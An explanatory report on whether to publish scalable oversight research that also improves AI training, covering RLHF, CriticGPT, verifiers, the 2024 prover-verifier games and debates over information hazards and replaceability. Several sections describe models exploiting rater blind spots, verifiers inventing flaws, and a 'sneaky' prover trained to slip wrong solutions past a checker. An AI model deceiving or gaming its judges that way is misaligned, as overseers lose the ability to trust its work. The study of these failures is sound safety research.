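# Publishing or withholding scalable oversight results that also improve AI training

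## What scalable oversight is and why its results also improve training

Scalable oversight means methods that let people, usually with help from AI, judge AI work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the field. The first, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), is the problem of aligning a model during training when human oversight is limited. The second, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An oversight result is any finding from this research, whether a method, a training recipe, a measurement, a proof or a failure.

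Scalable oversight counts as safety research because it aims to keep AI systems under human supervision. But many of its results also make models more capable, so a group that has such a result must decide whether to publish it.

### When the judge cannot tell

Developers train AI assistants partly on judgements of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The predicted rating is a training signal, which is a score or other feedback used to make a model produce some outputs more often than others. RLHF works because judging an answer usually takes less effort than writing a good one.

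Training on a judge's ratings stops working when the judge cannot tell good work from work that only looks good. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example from OpenAI. A ChatGPT model wrote a Python function to block access to files outside one folder. The function compared the start of the file's path with the folder's name, which looks right, but a user can defeat it by giving a neighbouring folder a name that begins the same way. A rater who misses the flaw gives the code a high score, and training then makes the model write such code more often. The same researchers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

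Larger models may make this problem worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the possibility that a larger reward model learns a rater's blind spots more accurately, and that a more capable assistant then exploits them more effectively.

### Four ways to help the judge

Even crude help can improve people's answers. According to Anthropic's summary of the 2022 paper, people who answered questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. Researchers have since focused on more structured kinds of help.

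One scalable oversight method is the AI-written critique. McAleese and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find errors in model-written code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then ranked critiques of it, so the researchers always had a known error to check the critic against. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

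In debate, two models argue for competing answers and a person judges the arguments instead of doing the task. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

A third approach divides a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise and recombine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two versions, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Process supervision, a related method, scores each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. It has worked well in mathematics, where a step often has a checkable result, but steps in open-ended work by AI agents often have no checkable result.

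In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is less capable than the student. A small model stands in for a human and labels examples imperfectly. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels, hoping it will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a strong model can beat its weak teacher under certain assumptions, but also that the teacher's quality limits the gain and that too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's labels. The method is also a way to get more capability out of a model, and the original paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), is subtitled "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision".

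### From a better judge to a better model

Judging affects training directly. A model produces several answers to a task, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm uses those scores, its only information about quality, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A toy calculation shows how a more accurate judge strengthens the training signal. Suppose the model gives a good answer with probability *p*, and the judge approves good answers with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*. The average reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so it rises with *p* at the rate *a* − *b*. If the judge approves both kinds equally often, this rate is zero and training does not favour good answers. If an assistant helps the judge cut *b* from 0.5 to 0.1 while *a* stays at 0.9, the rate doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

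A judge's mistakes do more harm in real training, because some kinds of bad answer win approval more often than others. If one kind wins approval more often than good answers do, enough training will teach the model to produce it. A judge that is harder to fool in this way lets a developer train the model for longer before it starts exploiting the judge's mistakes, and the additional training makes the model more capable.

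In this report, a model's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what its developers or users intend. A result is dual-use if it helps both to keep AI systems under human supervision and to make them more capable.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, demonstrates the whole chain from building a better verifier to using it to train a better model. The researchers wanted a model that writes rigorous proofs. Checking final answers would not work, because many proofs have no final number and a correct number can follow from bad reasoning. They instead trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing flaws, so they trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the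 verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator, and in the last two training iterations automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. With heavy computation at answer time, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

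Oversight researchers would recognise almost every component, including AI critiques, a check on the critic, and AI help for human annotators, but the stated goal was to make AI more capable at mathematics.

A better judge also seems to help most where answers are hardest to check unaided. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared verifiers by training models on the rewards each one gave. On problems with numerical or other simple answers, the choice of verifier made little difference, with average scores ranging only from 28.67 to 30.45. On problems whose answers were complex mathematical expressions, performance varied a great deal with the verifier. Learning to judge can also improve a model's reasoning directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports this effect from training a model to mark solutions right or wrong.

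Most safety research contributes less directly to capabilities than scalable oversight does. A test for dangerous abilities shows a developer what a model can do, but not how to change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors, warns that optimising against a monitor can make it less reliable, which gives developers a reason to keep the output of monitors on deployed systems out of training. Scalable oversight methods, by contrast, are often designed for use in training. OpenAI's plan for aligning very capable systems, quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, proposed AI-assisted evaluation "to provide a training signal on tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate".

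The Singapore statement therefore calls scalable oversight "not uniquely useful for safety" and warns that it could push capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* goes further, arguing that from one point of view the field looks mostly like capabilities research.

That is too broad, because a judge that works well for training may not work well for people. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference, based on experience with OpenAI's automated code reviewer. During training, a grader should catch as many errors as possible; false alarms do little harm, and the grader can use extra information about the task. A reviewer that reports to engineers has to guess at their intentions and raise few false alarms, or they will stop using it. So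 a finding about how to catch more bugs may improve training much more than a finding about how to present doubts to a busy engineer.

The same reviewer shows that AI-assisted oversight is now part of ordinary work. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 external code submissions a day, and inside OpenAI programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That may be right for formal protocols such as debate, but if the term covers AI help for human checkers generally, the code reviewer appears to be a counterexample.

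### A worked example: the prover-verifier games of 2024

In July 2024 OpenAI published an experiment that combined both uses in one training run. It used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems, which were a sensible test at the time. The problems would be trivial for current systems, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* with a problem in ordinary training, which is that a model can become harder to supervise as it gets better at a task. When they rewarded a model only for reaching the correct answer, its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and late in training became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024),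 human checkers with little time made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier with roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The same model played two prover roles, set by its prompt. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that did so.

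Training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against that verifier. A solution with a below-average verifier score received a flat penalty of −1. A solution above the average received its score as a reward if its correctness matched the role, and as a penalty if it did not.
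3. They added the new solutions, including the successful deceptions, to the verifier's training data and started again from the original models.

A trick that fooled one verifier therefore became a training example for the next. The theory behind the game requires completeness, which means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. It also requires soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same class wrote it. The researchers proved that an idealised equilibrium of the game meets both requirements, but this doesn't guarantee that real language models will. A later paper, *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argues that the underlying protocol has important theoretical limitations.

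The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds and stayed readable, but it achieved only about half the improvement that correctness-only training had produced. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for correctness-only training.

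To measure the effect on people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Excluding four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on, and by the end these were as easy to check as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. The evidence that contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors is weaker, because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have distorted the results.

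The verifier also improved. Attacks by new deceptive provers trained against it generally needed more training steps in later rounds. But a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

The parts of the experiment serve different purposes. The readable style helps supervision, but in this version it reduced accuracy. The sneaky prover also helps supervision, mainly by producing subtle errors for training critics, though a model trained to fool checkers could obviously be misused. Correctness-only training improves capability, but human checkers did measurably worse with it. The verifier helps both supervision and capability, as a side experiment showed. The researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. Over successive rounds, the prover could generally train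 for longer before it began to exploit the score, and larger verifiers led to higher peak accuracy. The researchers found no good evidence that this variant helped human readers.

It is unclear how far the results extend beyond arithmetic, because the method needed a known correct answer for every training problem and the team used only one, fairly easy dataset.

### What there is to publish

"Publishing the result" can mean releasing several quite different things.

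| Part | Example from the prover-verifier work | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Train a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker one can check | A direction to try |
| Evidence that it works | Accuracy, attack tests and human checkers' scores | A reason to spend money on the method, and grounds for trusting or doubting it as a safeguard |
| The recipe | The reward rule, the mixture of old and new solutions, the workable range of verifier sizes | Less trial and error |
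| Code and data | Kim and Lee's code for their later version, which runs on openly available models | A working copy to use, test or extend |
| Failures | Verifiers of the wrong size, a reward rule that trained poorly, the flawed pilot | Dead ends to avoid, and warnings about where oversight breaks |

The risk does not simply increase down the table. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an essay on dual-use safety work, warns that even vague details about a technique can be enough to reproduce it. The prover-verifier work is a mild example. Kirchner and colleagues suggested in their discussion that one model might solve the problem and a second might rewrite the solution in a form that can be checked. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, later built such a system with much smaller models. Their solver was 57.0% accurate and the rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate,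 compared with 22.3% for their own version of the original game. The legibility tax almost disappeared, although they ran no tests with human readers.

To use a result, a large company with its own engineers and computers may need little more than the idea and good evidence that it works. Code and data matter more to academics and small groups, who also do much of the outside checking. Some findings reveal very little. For example, the finding that training a model only for correctness makes its solutions harder for people to check is a warning to anyone who supervises such a model, but it contains no new way to make one stronger.

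Suppose a group has built a verifier for tasks that people struggle to check, and strong models rarely fool it. If the group publishes everything, other developers can supervise their models better and outsiders can look for the verifier's weaknesses, but every developer, careful or careless, also gets a better training signal. If the group keeps everything private, its rivals don't get that signal, but their oversight is also weaker and the verifier gets no outside scrutiny. The group can also release only some parts, delay publication, or share the work with a few outsiders under agreed terms.

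## How to weigh publishing against withholding

The group has to compare what would happen if it published its verifier with what would happen if it kept the work private. It will use the verifier itself either way, so it only needs to consider what everyone else would do differently. That depends on who would use the result for safety, who would use it for capabilities, how much sooner they would have it, and what outside checking would add.

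### Four estimates

The safety gain depends on how other developers use the verifier, and the uses that improve safety often have drawbacks. After the prover-verifier experiment, for example, a company in a hurry could have used the verifier as a reward and skipped the readability training, which sacrifices some accuracy (the "legibility tax").

A more capable model is not harmful in itself, so the capability harm also needs an explanation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence, offers one based on how safety researchers use current AI systems in their work. If developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use systems at each capability level before stronger ones replace them. A single published verifier won't double the speed of the field, but it does reduce this time.

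A better verifier can also remove a company's reason for holding a system back. Suppose a company releases a system only if it estimates the chance of a disaster at below 1%, and its current estimate is 3%. It runs a published verifier, finds nothing wrong, lowers its estimate to 0.5% and releases the system. If the verifier misses one kind of failure and the true chance is 2%, publishing it has led to a release that the company's own rule should have prevented.

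Publishing gives others a result only slightly sooner if the result is highly replaceable, meaning that they would soon have produced it anyway. If a rival was three months from building the same verifier, publishing brings the verifier's safety and capability uses forward by only three months. Researchers still disagree about how replaceable even RLHF was.

Outside checking matters most when developers are about to rely on a result. In the 1% rule example, an outsider who found the verifier's blind spot would have stopped the release. The group can get some of this benefit without full publication by letting vetted outsiders replicate the study with materials kept private, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes.

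### Information hazards

The potential harm from publication is usually called an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so a flawed verifier that developers wrongly trust is a different problem.

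Several of Bostrom's categories apply to oversight results. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or, here, the verifier's code and trained weights. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because a capable developer can sometimes learn where to work from a demonstration that something is possible.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially useful possibility among many that are already public. Researchers may overlook this hazard because oversight methods often recombine familiar parts, such as critics and reward models. Publishing a result can still help a company by showing which of hundreds of published techniques works. Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the idea is valuable.

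Publishing these results most closely fits what Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences even if no one has an enemy. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by learning something, which hurts the company that loses its advantage but may not harm the public. A company that calls its verifier an information hazard could mean either kind of hazard.

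Bostrom's paper catalogues possible harms but does not weigh them against benefits. He allows that, even after accounting for every hazard, the benefits of information may be so large that people invest too little in finding and spreading it. So showing that an oversight result is an information hazard does not by itself justify withholding it.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

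A commercially valuable technology is very hard to stop, but people may be able to change whether it arrives before or after other technologies. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean developing vaccines and sensors before new weapons.

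Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal that research funders and regulators favour defensive technologies, safety technologies and less risky substitutes. They say this requires being able to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing, and conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

The principle suggests publishing findings that help safety more than capabilities and withholding the rest. It is easy to apply to a warning, such as the one about correctness-only training, or to an efficient recipe for training reward models. But it gives little guidance on a verifier that helps both safety and capabilities.

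In the 2002 essay, Bostrom considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and so increases its lead over potential enemies. By the same reasoning, a careful AI company could keep a dual-use verifier private, because it would gain better supervision and a longer lead while its less careful rivals gained nothing. The weakness is that almost any company could use this argument, since few would call themselves irresponsible.

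Researchers who defend dual-use work by saying that it helps safety more than capabilities also need to consider which safety work it helps, because some can proceed in parallel and some can't. Suppose that safety requires twelve years of theoretical work in which each step builds on the last, and that dangerous systems are fifteen years away. Publishing a result that saves hundreds of person-years of testing but brings those systems forward by four years would leave eleven years for the theory, one fewer than it needs. If testing had been the bottleneck, the same result could have been well worth publishing.

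However, an early speedup in AI progress may not bring dangerous systems forward by the same amount, because progress also depends on chips, investment and trained people. Suppose safety researchers lose a year now because of publication, but progress then slows and they regain half a year later. If the later time is twice as useful to them, because they can study systems closer to the dangerous ones, the loss and the gain cancel. Whether publishing does harm therefore depends partly on when researchers lose time.

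### Attackers, defenders and companies that are both

People in computer security have long debated when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, extended the question to scientific research in general. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but unlikely to have discovered it themselves. It does little for those who already have the knowledge, would soon find it, or can't use it. How much it helps defenders depends largely on whether an adequate defence exists and whether they can put it in place.

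Software flaws often meet these conditions. An attacker may find the flaw without help, and once the vendor knows about it, it can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed the conclusion that disclosure favours defence without checking that the conditions hold for AI. No vendor can send out a patch for a general improvement in training.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, describes the balance between offense and defense as unsettled because a system that speeds up defensive science can also speed up offensive science. The survey found no public benchmark that measures this balance for agents that run the whole research process themselves.

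The framework is also hard to apply to scalable oversight because the attacker and the defender may be the same company. A developer that uses the verifier to catch faulty code is a defender. If it then trains on the verifier's scores and builds a model it cannot control, it also creates the danger. It may do both in one training run without intending harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a partial answer in an appendix, which replaces attackers with careless users. This removes the need for hostile intent but still suggests two separate groups of people. For a single company, the question is whether its ability to supervise grows faster than the abilities of the model it supervises. Suppose the verifier lets the company's staff check tasks that take an expert a week, up from a day. If training with the verifier also produces a model that can do tasks that take an expert a month, the staff can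 check more than before, but a larger share of what the model can do is more than they can check.

It therefore makes more sense to consider each likely adopter separately. A careful company with weak tools might gain a lot of safety from the verifier, while a company that already has a good judge might gain little safety or capability. A company that never intended to check its model's work would gain mostly capability.

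The original picture still fits one part of the problem. Someone who wants to get malicious code past an AI reviewer could practise against a published copy until an attempt succeeded. The attacker and the defender are different people in this case, so the group can ask the usual security questions about who would find the weakness first and how quickly users could replace the reviewer.

### A simple model

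A short formula shows how the four estimates combine. It is only an illustration: the units are arbitrary, the numbers are invented, and a real oversight result would not come with such figures attached. Let

- *S* be the safety gain from other people's use of the result,
- *C* be the harm from faster capabilities,
- *E* be the gain from outside checks, and
- *r* be the chance that others publish the same result anyway.

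If others publish anyway, both *S* and *C* arrive whatever this group does. The group's decision changes them only in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − *r*. The net value of publishing, compared with withholding, is therefore

(1 − *r*)(*S* − *C*) + *E*.

The middle column of the table applies the formula to an example result whose capability harm outweighs its safety gain, with *S* = 6, *C* = 10 and *E* = 2. The right-hand column changes one assumption about outside checks, explained below.

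| Chance that others publish anyway | Net value of publishing | Net value if the others' version would attract the same checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.8 | +1.2 | −0.4 |

People usually bring up replaceability to defend publishing, because releasing a result that was coming anyway does little harm. By the same reasoning, it also does little good. If the first two numbers are swapped, so that *S* = 10 and *C* = 6, the value of publishing falls from 6 when nobody else would publish to 2.8 when the chance that someone else would is 0.8. A researcher can't consistently take credit for a paper's safety benefits while excusing its capability effects because someone else would have written it.

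In the middle column, publishing becomes worthwhile only because *E* stays at its full value while the other terms shrink. This assumes that outsiders would examine this group's own code, data and claims, and that they couldn't do so through another group's paper. If the other paper would attract equally useful checks, *E* shrinks too and the formula becomes (1 − *r*)(*S* − *C* + *E*). The net value then moves towards zero as *r* rises but never changes sign. So a group that relies on replaceability to justify publishing a harmful result should be able to say what outsiders would learn specifically from its version.

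The formula also gives an estimate of what partial release might achieve. Suppose nobody else would publish, and the group lets a few trusted outsiders test the verifier without making it public. If they provide half the value of outside checks and leak nothing, the group gains 1 instead of losing 2.

So far, a result that others find always becomes public. A rival might instead find it and keep it secret. The rival would then train stronger models with it, while other developers would get none of the shared safety gain. Call the resulting harm *H* and its probability *q*. Withholding now has an expected cost of *qH*, so the net value of publishing becomes

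(1 − *r*)(*S* − *C*) + *E* + *qH*.

One company with the verifier should do less harm than a whole industry with it, so let *H* be 5, half of *C*. If nobody else would publish, the two choices break even when *q* is 0.4, and publishing is better by 1 when *q* is 0.6. Withholding looked better by 2 when nobody else had the result, but it looks worse when one rival is likely to have it alone.

Fear of a secret rival isn't always a reason to publish, since *H* is smaller if the rival also uses the verifier to supervise its own models. The formula also leaves out the group's own lead. A careful company may use its lead to spend longer on safety, and publishing gives up some of that time. A company that uses its lead to release products sooner doesn't have this reason to withhold.

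### When one group decides for everyone

When several groups hold the same result, it becomes public if any one of them publishes it. Suppose ten groups have found the same harmful result, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* groups errs with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if no group is selfish or biased. The most optimistic group makes the decision, and the more groups there are, the further its estimate is likely to lie above the truth. In one of the paper's examples, each person's estimate equals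 the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50% with only four people.

The 65% figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same assumption, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication falls to 10%. Oversight researchers read the same papers and move between the same few companies, so the figure for ten real groups would probably lie between the two.

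Arguments from replaceability make the curse worse. If one of the ten groups correctly judges the result to be harmful, there is still about a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will misjudge it and publish. With *r* = 0.61 and the first set of numbers from the model, the net value of publishing is about +0.45, so the group publishes. Every other group that judges correctly can reason the same way, so a 10% chance of error in each group makes it nearly certain that someone publishes a result that all of them would have done better to withhold.

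Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this problem by counting only the chance that someone outside the scientific community discovers the knowledge independently, not the chance that other researchers publish it. That makes sense for a rule meant for the whole research community, because the rule would change what other researchers do. A group acting alone, without such a rule, still has to consider what the others will do.

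The same arithmetic leads to too much withholding when every reviewer has a veto. Suppose ten reviewers must all approve a harmless result, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful. At least one will block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this case as equivalent to the first with the sign reversed, so adding reviewers does not by itself improve a procedure's decisions. If the ten reviewers decided by majority vote instead, six of them would have to make the same mistake to block the result, which has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of happening. Shared assumptions would make this considerably more likely, but a majority vote would still do better than ten vetoes.

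Some caution about release makes sense because a group can still publish a withheld result later but can't recall one it has published. However, reviewers seldom learn that they have been too strict, since the loss from blocking a good paper usually goes unseen, while a harmful publication may eventually show its effects.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's tendency to act too often. They suggest several ways to do it:

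- The groups can pool their evidence and reasoning. This is difficult when the information is itself the hazard, since pooling it means spreading it.
- Each group can ask what it would believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic of all, and raise its standard accordingly. In one version of their model, two people should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and four people only at about 1.
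- The groups can defer to an existing institution or hold a vote, whatever each of them privately believes.

A large group of American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

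The main objection also draws on history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points to people who did great good by acting against the prevailing view, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The essay argues that society already punishes dissent in many ways and that a general principle of conformity would add another. It argues that anyone who wants a project stopped should base their case on specific harms.

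Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that the principle might have done more harm than good in the past. But they reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that the curse may once have offset an excessive deference to authority that is now weaker in science.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters where society has no protection against optimists' mistakes. Many institutions already provide that protection. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite early signs of side effects, because later trials will test for them. Such protection tends to be missing for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong places future AI in all three categories. This suggests that a group with an oversight result should worry more about acting alone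 when no one could correct a mistake after publication.

The unilateralist's curse also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A company that publishes to attract staff, or withholds to protect its product, is acting at least partly in its own interests, which pooling estimates with its rivals will not change.

### Can anyone estimate the quantities?

A sceptic could accept all this reasoning and still find it useless, because nobody knows *S*, *C*, *E* or *r*. For example, if *S* is 6, *E* is 2, *r* is 0.5 and *C* could be anywhere between 7 and 13, the net value of publishing ranges from +1.5 to −1.5, so the formula cannot show whether publishing is better than withholding.

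The categories are uncertain as well as the numbers. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, an essay about interpretability research (the study of AI models' inner workings), objects that people combine very different effects into single quantities called "capabilities" and "alignment". For example, a tool that helps engineers adjust an existing system and a discovery that leads to a new kind of system both count as capability gains. The essay adds that even when researchers visibly rush to exploit a published method, they may make less progress than they would have made without it.

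Some of the uncertainty can be measured. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how closely scores on AI safety benchmarks follow models' general capabilities. It found that it was hard to predict which benchmarks would be uncorrelated with capabilities, and recommended that future benchmarks report the correlation. This is a reason to distrust intuitions about which work is "pure safety". But a correlation across existing models does not show how much a particular paper would speed up rivals who read it.

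A group can get some evidence about *C* and *S* by testing its own result before deciding whether to publish. It could train one model with the new verifier and another with an ordinary judge, then measure the difference in capability. It could also measure how many more errors human checkers catch with the verifier's help. These tests would not provide evidence about who would adopt the method or how soon others would find it.

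Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers assess the safety and capability effects of their work together, and supplied a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for doing so. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, acknowledges in its sheet that better reward modelling may bring further capability gains in leading systems and so hasten the risks the work was meant to reduce. A completed sheet doesn't measure these effects, but it states an assumption that critics can challenge.

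The sceptic's objection also applies to every alternative. A group that always publishes assumes that the harms are usually smaller than the benefits, and a group that never publishes assumes the reverse. The group also doesn't always need exact values. In the model, publishing a result with *C* greater than *S* is worthwhile when *E* exceeds (1 − *r*)(*C* − *S*). A group that is confident that outside checks are worth little and that nobody else is close to the result has a fairly clear answer. If the plausible values fall on both sides of that threshold, the group has a reason to look for a low-effort way to learn more before making a choice it can't reverse.

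### Who makes the estimates

The evidence about *C* and *r* is thin enough that an honest person can settle on convenient estimates. A researcher whose career depends on publications has a reason to find that *C* is small and *r* is high, while a company that wants to protect a product has a reason to find the opposite.

Bostrom saw a risk of bias towards both publishing and withholding. He wrote that scholars are likely to favour their own fields, so less prejudiced outsiders should help decide which knowledge to promote. But he also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a culture of secrecy use access to secrets for status and power. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on confidentiality.

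He also described a risk he called a norm hazard. Norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and if researchers allow themselves convenient exceptions, others may start to do the same. If an oversight group hides a failed method to avoid embarrassment but claims the failure is hazardous, later claims of hazard become harder to believe. This harms the whole field, so a group that considers only its own result will tend to overlook that harm.

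Outside reviewers are the natural remedy, but they have to see at least part of the result to judge it, and they have their own interests. Academics may want more material to study, and reviewers from a competing company may want the verifier. A group can limit these problems by choosing reviewers who gain nothing from either decision and by writing down its estimates before it hears their recommendations. It can also ask whether it would accept the same argument from a competitor. A company that calls its own secrecy responsible, but calls a competitor's an excuse when the reasons are the same, has probably let its interests influence its estimates.

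## Whether others would have found it anyway: the case of human feedback

OpenAI researchers began publishing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as alignment research in 2017, and within six years it was central to commercial AI. Safety researchers still disagree about whether their work sped up the industry or companies would soon have found the method anyway. The debate is unusually well documented, so RLHF is a good case for testing claims about replaceability.

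### From a research project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered running an experiment with a program in place of the human judge, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The first paper, with co-authors from DeepMind, came out that year. An early prototype with language models did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and hoped to move on from RLHF to debate, started a larger team in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over and published a follow-up that seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products.

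Eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) told this history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* as part of a defence of the work. He saw RLHF as a first step towards what is now called scalable oversight. Debate and recursive reward modelling both train a model on judgements that are expensive to collect, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. RLHF showed that it could work with an unaided person as the judge, and researchers could then try to improve the judge.

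John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the commercial side of this history in a May 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. OpenAI's early models continued whatever text they were given, so a question might produce more questions. The company used human feedback to make models that followed instructions, and these became its main commercial use of reinforcement learning. Schulman's team had also built WebGPT, which answered questions with the help of a web browser. Its users wanted to ask follow-up questions, so the team made the next version conversational. They based it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. Chat also made feedback easier to collect, because the people labelling data already had an intuition for how a helpful robot should behave.

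OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January, according to an estimate from the bank UBS, it had 100 million monthly users.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano's case for having done the work rests on four premises.

1. **The work was for later oversight methods.** The simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate a model's actions and train it on those evaluations. Researchers can't study how this fails, or persuade others that it fails, until someone has built the basic version.
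2. **It sped up AI very little.** In early 2023 Christiano thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that his involvement in RLHF and early language model training from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten.
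3. **Others would have done it.** RLHF becomes more valuable as models improve, so companies had a growing reason to develop it whatever safety researchers did.
4. **Earlier progress leaves less room for sudden jumps.** Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and spent less on it, then caught up abruptly. Christiano would rather that training the first transformative system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since developers at the lower figure could still make rapid progress by spending more. He also thinks that most useful safety work will happen on systems close to the dangerous ones. He expects these effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

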